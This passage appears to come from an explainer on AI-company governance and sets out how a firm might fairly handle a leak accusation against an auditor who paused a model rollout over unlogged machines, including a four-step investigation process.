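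Accusations of leaking are harder to deal with, because auditors handle so many secrets. If an auditor handles 2,000 sensitive files a year and makes a minor mistake with one in a thousand, such as saving it in the wrong folder, the chance of at least one mistake in a year is 1 − 0.999^2,000, or about 86%. A manager who wanted to get rid of the auditor could probably find a mistake to use as a reason. One way to tell whether the punishment is retaliation is to compare it with what the company did to other people who made the same mistake.

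Some leaks are serious, however, and a company can't let a suspect keep opening files while a committee arranges a meeting. Suppose that on Wednesday evening, a few hours after the auditor in the earlier case pauses Friday's rollout, the head of research reports that the auditor has sent METR a list of the machines that recorded nothing. Such a list would help an attacker. The company could handle the accusation in this order:

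1. The security team suspends the auditor's account that evening and gives the deputy head of audit the same access, so that the inquiry into the logs carries on. The pause stays in force.
2. The auditor remains on full pay and receives the allegation in writing within two working days, with the messages or files behind it.
3. The board committee appoints an investigator from outside the company, who finds out what the auditor sent, whether anyone had approved it, how clear the rule was and how the company treated similar cases.
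4. Independent directors decide within 30 days and give the auditor written reasons. The head of research can give evidence but has no part in the decision.

The auditor may have had permission to send the list to METR, or may have sent it under a rule that nobody had explained properly. If the auditor was reckless, the directors could dismiss the auditor and still uphold the pause, because the machines recorded nothing for nine days regardless of who heard about it.
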